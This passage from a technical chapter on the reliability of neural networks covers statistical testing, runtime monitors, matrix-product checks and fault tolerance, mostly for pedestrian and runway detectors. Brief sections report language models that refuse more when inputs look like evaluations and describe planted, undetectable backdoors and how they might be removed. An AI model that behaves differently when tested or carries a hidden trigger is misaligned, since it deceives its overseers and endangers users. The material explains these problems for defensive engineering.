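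Their 2011 article gives more weight to evidence from good development practice and proofs. These aim to eliminate faults altogether, so they support a belief that the system is perfect, not that it has some particular low failure rate. If an engineer has good reason to be 99% sure that a system contains no faults, its chance of running without failure is at least 99%, however long it operates. The proof for the example network provides such a reason for inputs from 0 to 9. Bensalem and colleagues think that this argument fails for most machine learning, because failures are so easy to find that a perfect model is unlikely to exist for a real-world task.

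Statistical testing is still useful despite these limits. Littlewood and Strigini say that how much reliability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. They reject a common reading of the 1993 article, that it set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, below which nobody could prove anything. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that doing so is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate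 this way.

A determined tester could run the 30,000 demands in the table. The UK nuclear guidelines rely on this modest figure and leave the rest of the required safety to separate, redundant mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as one way to avoid the problem, by designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect.

### A statistical guarantee in two steps

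Bensalem and colleagues propose to carry statistical guarantees from a neural network up to the whole system. The first step examines the system with all its components, largely in simulation, and establishes what it needs from the network. The second step examines the network itself. For a requirement φ, such as "the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian", the guarantee has the form

P(err(φ) ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

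Here err(φ) is the error in judging whether the system satisfies φ, and ε and δ are small. The testing bound has a similar form, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 3/n.

The designers of one runtime monitor added it because they do not think a network alone can reach a useful guarantee. Before operation, they record how the network internally represents many known inputs and enclose similar representations in boxes. Some boxes stand for correct decisions and others for incorrect ones. In operation, the monitor accepts a decision only if the input's representation falls into a box for correct decisions. The designers also estimate the error rate inside each box and the share of future inputs that will fall into any box.

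The number of examples limits these estimates too. If a box contains 300 examples and the network was right on all of them, the 3/n bound puts the error rate in that box below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that Bensalem and colleagues suggest, gives a looser bound of about 7%. Strictly, the 300 examples must be different from those used to place the box, or they are not an independent test.

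Errors that occur together make it harder to extend a guarantee from the network to the whole car. A single error rate for the detector is enough if its failures are independent of those of other components. But heavy rain can both hide a pedestrian from the camera and lengthen the braking distance. In such cases, Bensalem and colleagues recommend a separate guarantee for the particular input. They leave the formula for combining the estimates to future work, so their proposal does not yet provide a guarantee. They also acknowledge that the guarantee would be weaker than a proof that no failure can occur, which they consider infeasible in such an uncertain environment.

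### Whether the tests resemble use

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent samples from the situations where people will use the system. The assumption fails if a tester counts every frame of a video as a trial, because ten frames from the same second show almost the same scene.

A network's error rate also depends on its *operational profile*, the probability of each input it may receive. Bensalem and colleagues define the overall error rate as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs on which the network is wrong. If both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 9, its output is never smaller than the larger input, so tests in that range will never find a violation. If somebody then uses the network on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, the output is too small for about 94% of the pairs, even though the weights are the same and every test result was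 correct.

The error rate can also be high in rare situations even when the overall rate is low. Suppose a detector passes a million independent tests, ten of which show people behind large umbrellas. The bound for all situations is three failures in a million, but the bound for people behind umbrellas is 26%, because it is based on only ten tests. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainier city, where such people are a hundred times as common, failures to detect them also become a hundred times as frequent.

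Littlewood and Strigini observed this with ordinary software. The reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and nobody knew how to convert the failure rate at one site into the rate at another. A stated operating domain reduces the difficulty by ruling out the worst mismatches, such as using a system in snow after testing it only in summer. Some difficulty remains, because situations within the domain can still occur at different frequencies in testing and in use. Rueß and Burton add that cars operate in an *open context*, an environment that nobody can specify completely because it contains situations no designer has thought of and changes over time. For example, when electric scooters appeared in cities, test images from earlier years became less representative.

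Testers can fill some gaps with simulated scenes of fog, snow or crashes, which lets them run more tests of rare situations without endangering anyone. But Bensalem and colleagues caution that a simulated image can look real to people and still differ from a real one in ways that affect the network. Testers also can't simulate a situation they haven't thought of.

### Models that behave differently in tests

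A language model's behaviour can depend on whether its input looks like a test. In a 2026 experiment cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Großmann takes this as a sign that awareness of being evaluated can make a model appear safer than it is.

The experiment shows that knowledge about evaluations can change test results. It does not show how large the effect is in released models, which nobody deliberately trained on such texts. But developers collect training data from the public internet, which also contains descriptions of evaluations, so released models may have learned a similar association.

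If behaviour depends on such signs, running more tests does not help. A million passed tests support a failure probability of at most three in a million for inputs that look like tests, but they set no bound for other inputs. Testers can make tests more like real use by using recorded requests. This is harder for agents, because testers who do not want an agent to send real e-mails or delete real files have to build substitute systems, and these may contain signs that they are not real.

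### Faults that somebody planted

The faults discussed so far were accidental, and a random test had at least some chance of activating them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious supplier of some types of network can plant a fault that no efficient test can find, even with access to all the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

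The result does not cover every planted fault. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attack works only if the training procedure learns from these examples which inputs should trigger the malicious behaviour, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. Consistent with this, no planted rule in Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. The defender still has to obtain examples of the triggers, which may be the hardest part. A supplier who controls the whole training process can also plant faults in other ways, which the argument does not cover.

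It is sometimes possible to remove a planted fault without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method runs the network on other, randomly chosen inputs and calculates the answer for the input in question from the results, without relying on the network's own answer for that input.

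Finding the larger of two numbers illustrates the principle. Adding the same number c to both inputs increases the correct output by c. To find the larger of 4 and 7, one can choose a random c, say 1.5, give the network 5.5 and 8.5, and subtract 1.5 from its output. The example network outputs 8.52, so the result is 7.02. This avoids any wrong answer that a supplier planted for 4 and 7. Repeating the procedure with other values of c and taking the median also protects against a few wrong answers elsewhere. It does not remove the ordinary error from inaccurate weights, because that error affects nearly all inputs.

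Adding noise to the original input is less safe, because an attacker who knows which input matters can corrupt all the inputs close to it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore spread their questions over the whole range of ordinary inputs, where a network with good average accuracy must mostly be right.

The method depends on a known relation between the correct answers for different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes/no functions, including shallow decision trees. A dishonest supplier cannot undermine this assumption because it concerns the task, not the suspect network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real-world models. Nobody has found such a relation for images of pedestrians.

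## What runtime fault tolerance has to supply

Engineers who put a pedestrian detector on the road must therefore expect it to make errors in use, and the running system has to cover the gaps that proof and testing leave. A proof covers only inputs that meet its assumptions, so the system has to detect inputs that don't. After n successful tests, the failure probability can still be as high as about 3/n, and hardware faults can corrupt a calculation long after the last test, so the system has to tolerate the errors that remain. Since nobody can define a pedestrian, it also has to detect many errors without a correct answer to compare against.

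Developers of ordinary software are in a similar position. De Florio and Blondia report that software faults caused 81% of the outages in US switching systems in 1992. They also argue that testing and verification cannot remove every fault from an application spread over many computers, because its messages and computations can interleave in too many ways.

The system has to detect an error and recover from it before it becomes a failure. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead. If the brakes slow the car by 7 m/s every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 26 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, for the system to detect an error and start its *fallback*, the simpler behaviour that takes over after an alarm. The time between an error and its detection is the *detection latency*.

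### Detection and recovery

Conventional programs often fail in ways the processor can detect, such as dividing by zero or reading memory they aren't allowed to access, and the processor interrupts them. It detects no error when a neural network misses a pedestrian, because the network's output still consists of ordinary numbers. To catch such errors, engineers have to compare the output with something else, such as a limit on plausible values or data from another sensor.

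The location of this comparison in the system matters. De Florio and Blondia cite the *end-to-end argument*, a design principle from 1984. Even if a network never loses or corrupts a packet, the programs exchanging a file still have to check that the whole transfer succeeded. Similarly, error-correcting memory in the car can confirm that the detector's weights are unchanged, but not that the road is empty.

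After detecting an error, the system has to remove the erroneous state. Pelliccione and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this, some of which suit neural networks better than others.

*Rollback* returns the system to an earlier state that its designers assume to be correct. This works well if the cause of the error has gone away, as when radiation flips a bit once. Someone training a network can go back to the last saved weights, and should do so promptly because, as *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* points out, a single wrong value carries into every later training step. Rollback does little for a trained-in fault, because a deterministic network that missed a pedestrian will miss them again when given the same image. It also cannot return a car to where it was two seconds ago.

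*Rollforward* moves the system into a new state that is safe but may be less useful, for instance by slowing the car down or stopping it at the roadside. Traditional safety engineering relies on handing control to a responsible person, but Rueß and Burton note that this is often impossible for an autonomous system. Emergency braking has to start faster than any driver can react, so its designers need a safe state that the car can reach on its own.

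*Compensation* uses redundant information to continue the service without interruption. If a radar reports an obstacle that the camera network missed, the planning software can act on the radar's report.

All three leave the fault in place. *Fault handling* removes it by diagnosing the fault, isolating the faulty component, reconfiguring the system to work without it, and restarting whatever needs it. Pelliccione and colleagues describe this as much more disruptive than error handling, since part of the system usually has to stop in the meantime.

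With a neural network, even the diagnosis is difficult. In the network that approximates the larger of two numbers, the factor on x₂ is 0.9972 instead of 1 when x₂ is the larger input. This factor comes from four weights:

0.24 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 1.13 = 0.9972.

A slight increase in any one of the four weights would bring the factor to 1, so no single weight can be identified as the faulty one, and each correction would also change the output for other inputs. In a network with millions of weights, engineers can usually isolate only the network as a whole. They can then reconfigure the system by switching to an older version of the network or a different component.

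A restart reloads the weights from storage. This removes a flipped bit from working memory, but it does not remove a fault learned in training, because that fault is in the stored weights. Removing that fault requires changing the weights, usually by retraining.

The added mechanisms can themselves cause failures. Pelliccione and colleagues cite the report on the August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, and attribute the blackout mostly to badly designed fault tolerance. Diagnosis was poor, components took longer to recover than planned, and alarm systems failed.

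### Fault classes and mechanisms

De Florio and Blondia present a classification that distinguishes between physical faults, design faults and faults in the interaction with people or the environment. It also distinguishes permanent faults from temporary ones. The table adapts this classification to a system that contains a neural network.

| Fault | What can detect the resulting error | Does repeating the calculation help? |
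|---|---|---|
| Trained-in, such as a gap in the training data | A different source of information, or a rule that correct outputs must satisfy | No, the same weights give the same output |
| Bug in the surrounding software | Checks of results, a deadline timer, a separately written program | Only if the bug depends on timing |
| Temporary hardware fault, such as a flipped bit | Error-correcting memory, checksums, a second calculation | Yes, once correct values are back in memory |
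| Permanent hardware fault, such as a defective circuit | Checksums, a second calculation on another device | Only on another device |
| Unfamiliar input | A comparison of the input with the operating domain or the training data | No, as long as the situation lasts |
| Hostile input | Limits on what the system may do, whatever the network outputs | Not reliably, since the attacker can send the input again |

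Running a copy of the same network on a second computer detects many hardware faults but no faults learned in training, because both copies have the same weights. Pelliccione and colleagues make a similar distinction for software in general. Engineers typically use replication against hardware faults and separately designed versions against design bugs. They therefore have to decide which faults they expect before they choose a mechanism, and if they are wrong, even a well-built mechanism can be useless.

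### Checking one result

A runtime check has an advantage over a proof because it judges only one result at a time. Suppose a neural network plans a car's path for the next few seconds. A verifier would have to cover every traffic situation to prove that the network never plans a collision. An ordinary program can check one planned path by comparing each of its 50 points with the positions of, say, 20 known objects, which takes 1,000 distance calculations. This check misses collisions with objects that the car's sensors have not detected, but it finds every collision with the known objects at those points.

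Manuel Blum developed a theory of such checks, which he and a co-author set out at length in Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give his original definition. A *program checker* for a problem receives a program P that always stops, an input, and a number k that sets the desired confidence. It may also run P on other inputs. It must satisfy two conditions:

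- If P is correct on all inputs, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P's result for the given input is wrong, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P is right about this input but wrong about others, either answer is acceptable.

A checker could simply run a second program known to be correct and compare the results, but then nobody would need P. Kompella and Adleman therefore look for checkers that run much faster than any program that solves the problem. Their example is computing the remainder of aᵇ when divided by m, an operation common in encryption. The checker uses the rule that aᵇ times aᶠ equals aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose P claims that 2¹⁰ leaves the remainder 26 when divided by 1,000. The checker picks another exponent at random, say 3, and asks P about 2³ and 2¹³. P answers 8 and 192, both correctly. But 26 × 8 is 208, so at least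 one of the three answers must be wrong. (The correct remainder of 2¹⁰ is 24, and 24 × 8 is 192.)

This works only if P is usually right about other exponents, so the checker has to test that first. The check is still fast when the exponents are large, because doubling the number of digits in b adds only a fixed number of multiplications to the check, while it doubles the number that the fastest known method needs.

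Kompella and Adleman mention further advantages of checkers over proofs. A checker tests the program, hardware and operating system together, since an error in any of them can make the result wrong. Differences between a verified model and the running code therefore matter less. The same checker also works for every program that solves the same problem, so engineers could keep it when they retrain a network. But the definition of a checker covers only programs that always stop, so a real system also needs a timer that raises an alarm when no result arrives.

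Neural networks are difficult to check because a checker needs a definition of the correct result, or at least a rule that correct results obey, and nobody has one for recognising pedestrians. Such a definition or rule does exist for the calculations inside the network.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In one layer, for example, A might contain the incoming values, B the weights, and C the claimed product. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast test of such products in 1977:

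1. Choose a list r of random numbers, each either 0 or 1.
2. Compute Br, and multiply the result by A to get A(Br).
3. Compute Cr.
4. Accept the product if the two results are equal.

If C = AB, then Cr = A(Br) for any list of numbers r. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that testing this equality saves time because it replaces the product of two matrices with three products of a matrix and a single list.

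Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a hardware fault turns the 50 into 51 in the computed product C. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the test rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses the error. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal the error.

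A wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing one round. If the product is wrong, C − AB has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Once all the random numbers except rⱼ are fixed, the difference in that row is d·rⱼ plus a constant, which can be zero for at most one of the values rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the system calculates modulo a prime p and draws each random number from all p possible values, the chance is at most 1/p after a single round. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the test to language models, uses this version.

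Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes mkn steps, while one round of the test takes kn + mk + mn, according to *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026). If both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, the test takes about 50 million steps and the multiplication about 69 billion. For small matrices, reading the numbers from memory can make the test take longer than repeating the calculation.

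*Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports measurements for ten rounds of the test in 32-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. The test added 185% to the time needed to multiply matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 8.1% with 4,096 and 0.48% with 32,768. The step count alone would suggest only 0.7% at 4,096, but the measured figure is higher because GPUs multiply large matrices very efficiently, while the test's narrow products are limited mostly by memory speed.

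A language model that writes one word at a time for one user often multiplies a single list of values by a matrix of weights. *Maverick* notes that Freivalds' test saves nothing there, because computing Br takes as many steps as the multiplication itself. But the weights stay the same from one word to the next, so the system can compute Br in advance. Each check then takes k + n multiplications instead of kn, or 8,192 instead of about 17 million for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest preparing and storing random numbers this way for real-time systems. The stored list must stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could choose errors that the test misses.

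Rounding makes Cr and A(Br) differ slightly even on perfect hardware, so the test has to tolerate small differences. *Kernel Contracts* found that the test detected no errors at half the tolerance and every error at 1.5 times the tolerance or more. The bound of one in a million therefore applies only to errors that exceed the tolerance.

A related technique replaces the random list with fixed numbers and can sometimes repair the result. In the second row of the example, (43, 51), the sum is 94, but A and B imply 93, so the sum is too large by 1. Counting the second entry twice gives 145 instead of 143, a difference of 2. The ratio of the two differences, 2 to 1, shows that the second entry is wrong, and subtracting 1 restores it to 50. This is compensation, as described above. The technique can locate only one error at a time, so *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* first divides the entries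 into groups, and multiple errors usually fall into different groups. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) finds that checksums on selected layers of a language model can recover most of the accuracy lost to hardware errors, with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer, partly because transformer layers correct some errors themselves.

None of these methods detects a fault learned in training, because they check only that the computer multiplied the given values by the given weights. If those weights make the network bad at recognizing people behind umbrellas, its output will pass the check even when it is wrong.

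### Two comparisons for the example network

The network that approximates the larger of two numbers has a trained-in fault that a simple check of its output can detect. The requirement is that the output y be at least as large as both inputs, so the system accepts y only if

y ≥ x₁ and y ≥ x₂.

For the inputs (10, 10), the hidden neurons have the values 5.3, 10.3 and 0, and the output is

0.24 × 5.3 + 0.84 × 10.3 + 0.97 × 0 + 0.07 = 9.994.

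Both comparisons fail, because 9.994 is less than 10. The system can then compensate by using the larger input, 10, instead of the network's output. (This checker is not fast in the sense of Kompella and Adleman, because finding the larger number directly takes only one comparison.)

Engineers could also check the inputs. The earlier proof covers all inputs from 0 to 9, and four comparisons can confirm that both numbers lie in that range. This check raises an alarm at (10, 10) before the network runs. It also raises a false alarm at (9.5, 3), where the output of 9.510 meets the requirement. Checking the output avoids such false alarms, but checking the inputs is possible even when nobody can tell whether the output is right.

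The two comparisons still accept the wrong output for the inputs −10 and −20, because the requirement is too weak. Engineers could add a rule that the output must be within 1 of at least one input. Every output for inputs from 0 to 9 satisfies this rule. A better specification improves a runtime check as much as it improves a proof.

### How many failures remain

Suppose a network makes an error with probability p on each input. Its monitor detects an error with probability c, called the *coverage*, and recovery after a detected error succeeds with probability r. An error then causes no failure with probability cr, so the residual failure rate is

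p(1 − cr).

With p = 0.01, c = 0.935 and r = 0.99, this gives

0.01 × (1 − 0.935 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00074.

In a million inputs, the network makes 10,000 errors. The monitor misses 650 of them, and recovery fails for about 94 of the rest, which leaves about 744 failures. Fault tolerance therefore makes failures about 13 times rarer. Better recovery would help little, since even perfect recovery would leave the 650 missed errors. To get from one error in 100 inputs to one failure in a million, cr, the fraction of errors that are both detected and recovered from, would have to be 0.9999.

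The formula counts every unhandled error as a failure, although some errors do no harm. It also omits failures that false alarms cause. If a monitor raises an alarm on a fraction f of correct outputs, and an unnecessary fallback leads to a failure with probability q, the system has an additional failure rate of

(1 − p)fq.

With f = 0.05 and q = 0.02, this comes to 0.00099, more than the 0.00074 from unhandled errors. Rueß and Burton warn that wrongly triggered emergency braking can cause severe harm. A driver following too closely may hit a car that brakes for no reason. Engineers therefore cannot simply make a monitor more sensitive until it misses nothing.

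### Showing that the monitor works

A claim about a monitor's coverage also needs evidence, which is harder to collect when the network makes fewer errors. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses at most one error in 1,000, testers would have to see it detect about 3,000 errors in a row. Collecting that many errors takes about 300,000 inputs if the network makes an error on one input in 100, and about three billion if it makes one in a million inputs.

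Testers can save time by causing errors on purpose, but the coverage they measure then applies to the errors they chose. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) flipped bits in the results of matrix products stored in a 16-bit format. A checksum detected 304 of 400 flips in the exponent and none of 600 in the lowest digits. Khosla also cites an earlier study of computers with real hardware faults, in which checksums missed the corruption on 14 of 15 machines, apparently because it was too small to distinguish from rounding. The two studies used different number formats, so their rates are not directly comparable, but an engineer who relied on the 76% detection rate for exponent flips could badly overestimate protection against real faults.

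If the monitor is itself a neural network, it may have its own trained-in faults, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is as uncertain as the detector's. A second monitor that watches the first can have the same problem. This regress can end with a checker simple enough to prove correct. The two comparisons are such a checker, because every output they accept meets the requirement by definition. Their coverage for that requirement is exactly 1 regardless of how many weights the network has, and no testing is needed to establish it. Comparing two stored floating-point numbers involves no rounding, so the check introduces no rounding error.

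Even such a short program can contain a mistake. A failed calculation can produce "not a number", a value for which every comparison of size is false. A check that raises an alarm only if y < x₁ or y < x₂ would let this value through, whereas one that accepts y only if y ≥ x₁ and y ≥ x₂ would reject it. Khosla found a similar mistake in the study's analysis code, which had ignored results that were not finite and so understated the detection rate by up to 14 percentage points for some groups of flips.

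The proof also assumes that the checker's processor works and that x₁ and x₂ are the true inputs. Engineers can reduce the first risk by running the checker on separate hardware. They still have to validate the requirement, and they need something dependable to switch to after an alarm, such as a controller simple enough to verify.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this, but leaves the choice of measures to the provider. It sets no minimum coverage or maximum recovery time.

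The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, had postponed them. The reported dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, but the AI Act obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when making new rules under those laws. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications build on guidance from 2024, under which applicants determine whether the development evidence leaves a risk that calls for an additional layer of protection. One example is a monitor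 that checks the network's output in real time and hands over to a conventional backup system.

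## Detecting errors while the system runs

The runtime monitor of a pedestrian detector has no complete rule for correct outputs, so it has to look for indirect signs of an error. It can check whether the car is inside its operating domain, whether the camera image resembles the training images, and whether the network's output is plausible. It can also observe the network's internal values and reported confidence.

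### What a monitor can observe

Checking whether a system is within its operating domain takes little computation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for a landing system that finds the runway in camera images. The monitor compares six measurements with fixed limits. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, and its roll angle must be between −10 and 10 degrees. The limits come from the written description of the domain, so engineers can verify the monitor like any other short program. The monitor misses every error that occurs within the limits, and it cannot check a condition that nobody measures. The domain also required clear daylight and no fog, for example, but the data contained no information about weather or lighting.

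Engineers may not know in advance which conditions cause errors. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn them from a record of a network's mistakes. Their monitor groups driving situations by features such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast. Each group has a typical example p, such as a clear day on a city street with a contrast of 0.67. The degree to which a new situation o belongs to the group is

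1/(1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where ‖o − p‖ is the distance between the two and σ describes the group's spread. The degree is 1 at the typical example and ½ at distance σ. A learned rule for each group then predicts whether the network will make an error. People can read these rules and use them to narrow the operating domain. But if two images come from the same street in the same weather, this monitor treats them alike, even if only one of them shows a person behind an umbrella.

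Dario and colleagues compare an image with the training data by calculating its brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges. They fit a curve to the distribution of each quantity in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if an image falls outside any of the four ranges. Setting these thresholds requires no record of errors. However, the four quantities describe an image's overall appearance, so the monitor misses an unusual object in an otherwise ordinary scene.

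Other monitors check values inside the network. Dario and colleagues use boxes like those in the two-step statistical guarantee, built from the last layer's values for training images on which the network's detections were correct. Each box covers a group of these recorded values and spans the range from smallest to largest for every neuron. The monitor raises an alarm when new values fall outside all the boxes, so it misses errors whose values fall inside one.

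Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, instead compare the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network. They train additional layers to turn each set of values into a list of 64 numbers, a and b. The aim is for the two lists to point in the same direction if the detector has found everyone in the image, and in different directions if it has missed someone. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

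a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and a score below 0.843 raises an alarm. They chose this threshold on separate images to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method needs training images with labels that show where the detector missed people, and it can miss errors unlike those in the labelled images.

Checking reported confidence takes the least extra computation, because the network already produces it. A classifier gives each class a score z, and the softmax function divides each eᶻ by the sum of eᶻ over all classes, so the results add up to 1. Scores of 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "no pedestrian" become 0.88 and 0.12. A monitor raises an alarm if the largest result is below a threshold, which engineers choose using labelled examples. The monitor misses errors made with high confidence, and the softmax formula does not itself lower confidence for inputs unlike the training data. Object detectors assign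 confidence only to the objects they report, so a missed pedestrian has no confidence value to check.

Finally, a monitor can check whether the output makes sense. For example, it can raise an alarm if a detected car is implausibly large, or if a pedestrian disappears between one frame and the next. The thresholds come from knowledge of the task, such as how many frames a person can plausibly be out of sight. This kind of monitor misses plausible errors, including a pedestrian whom the network never detected in the first place. (Comparing several networks can expose some of these errors, provided the networks do not all make the same ones.)

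Three of these checks are easy to try on the network that approximates the larger of two numbers. Its operating domain is again 0 to 9, where the three hidden neurons reach at most 4.77, 10.17 and 9.27. These limits define a single box. The output rules require a result at least as large as both inputs and within 1 of at least one of them.

| Inputs | Output | Domain check | Box check | Output rules |
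|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9.5, 3) | 9.51, acceptable | false alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| (10, 10) | 9.994, too small | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| (−10, −18) | 8.06, wrong by 18 | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| (9, 0) | 9.77, too large by 0.77 | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

For the inputs −10 and −18, the hidden values are 0, 0 and 8.24, which lie inside the box even though the output is badly wrong. The last row is an error only if the surrounding system needs a more exact result, say within 0.5, and in that case none of the three checks detects it.

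### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

The inputs (9.5, 3) are outside the domain, yet the output is fine because the formula that works for inputs up to 9 still works slightly above 9. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found the same in a simulation where a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons pushed a cart left and right to balance a pole on it. After training the network, they changed the gravity or the pole's length or mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They considered a run safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps.

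In many settings, the movements were very different from those in training, but the pole stayed up. Changes in mass made little difference on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths caused failures. A monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar movement would often have stopped a controller that was working well.

Errors are just as possible on familiar inputs, because training reduces errors on the examples but may not eliminate them. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can rarely tell why a network fails on a particular familiar input. Attackers can also cause such errors by altering an image so slightly that people see no difference.

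Zimmermann and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv8 on 2,693 everyday photographs from the same collection as its training images. It found 64.3% of the people in them. They also tested three monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the images these accepted, depending on the monitor. It found 84.5% of the people in the images accepted by the monitor trained on its own misses. Most of the detector's misses evidently had little to do with unfamiliarity.

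These percentages exclude people in rejected images, so a monitor could also improve its result by rejecting crowded photographs, where a detector easily misses someone. The new monitor's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar images. Across six kinds, including cartoons, tattoos and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in images the new monitor accepted, compared with 29.8% to 32.8% for the other three monitors. On sketches, two of those three did better than the new monitor.

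### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare monitors of different kinds, Dario and colleagues use three measures. For n inputs, they are:

- *safety gain*: the number of inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output, divided by n;
- *residual hazard*: the number on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, divided by n;
- *availability cost*: the number on which the network is right and the monitor rejects its output, divided by n.

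Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The monitor's coverage is the safety gain divided by the error rate. If recovery always succeeds, the residual hazard equals the residual failure rate p(1 − cr) from the previous section.

In the landing study, Dario and colleagues trained a small version of the detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, some of them outside the operating domain. Each image contained one runway, which the network had to mark with a rectangle. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A rectangle counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true rectangle was at least 70% of the area the two covered together.

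The domain monitor and the overall-appearance monitor checked each image before the network ran, and the box monitor checked the network's values afterwards. The last column of the table below is derived from the three measures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
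| Appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Domain and appearance | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Domain and boxes | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Appearance and boxes | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

The domain and appearance monitors together did little better than chance. They reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 by rejecting about 35% of all images, but rejecting more images always reduces the residual hazard, even if the images are chosen at random. Rejecting 35% at random would have left a residual hazard of about 0.131. The error rate among the images the monitors accepted barely changed.

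The box monitor was more selective, rejecting 20% of the images the network got wrong and 8% of those it got right. Combined with the domain monitor, it reached the same residual hazard of 0.127 with an availability cost of 0.203 instead of 0.275. All three monitors together caught about half of the errors but unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical systems. The error rate of 17.7% among accepted images is also far too high for a landing aircraft.

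In a second experiment, they degraded the same images with excessive brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the change. The appearance monitor worked well against strong noise. The network was wrong on 81.6% of these images, and the monitor rejected them all. But with the weakest noise, it still rejected nearly every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. With one kind of blur at medium strength, it rejected 16% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the correct ones, so random rejection would have been better. The box monitor missed most errors on degraded images, including 94% of those under strong noise.

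A fixed appearance threshold detects some severe disturbances reliably, but it cannot account for how well the network performs under them, so it rejects some inputs unnecessarily. Whether these rejections are acceptable depends on how often such disturbances occur and how safe the fallback is.

### Checking a rule over time

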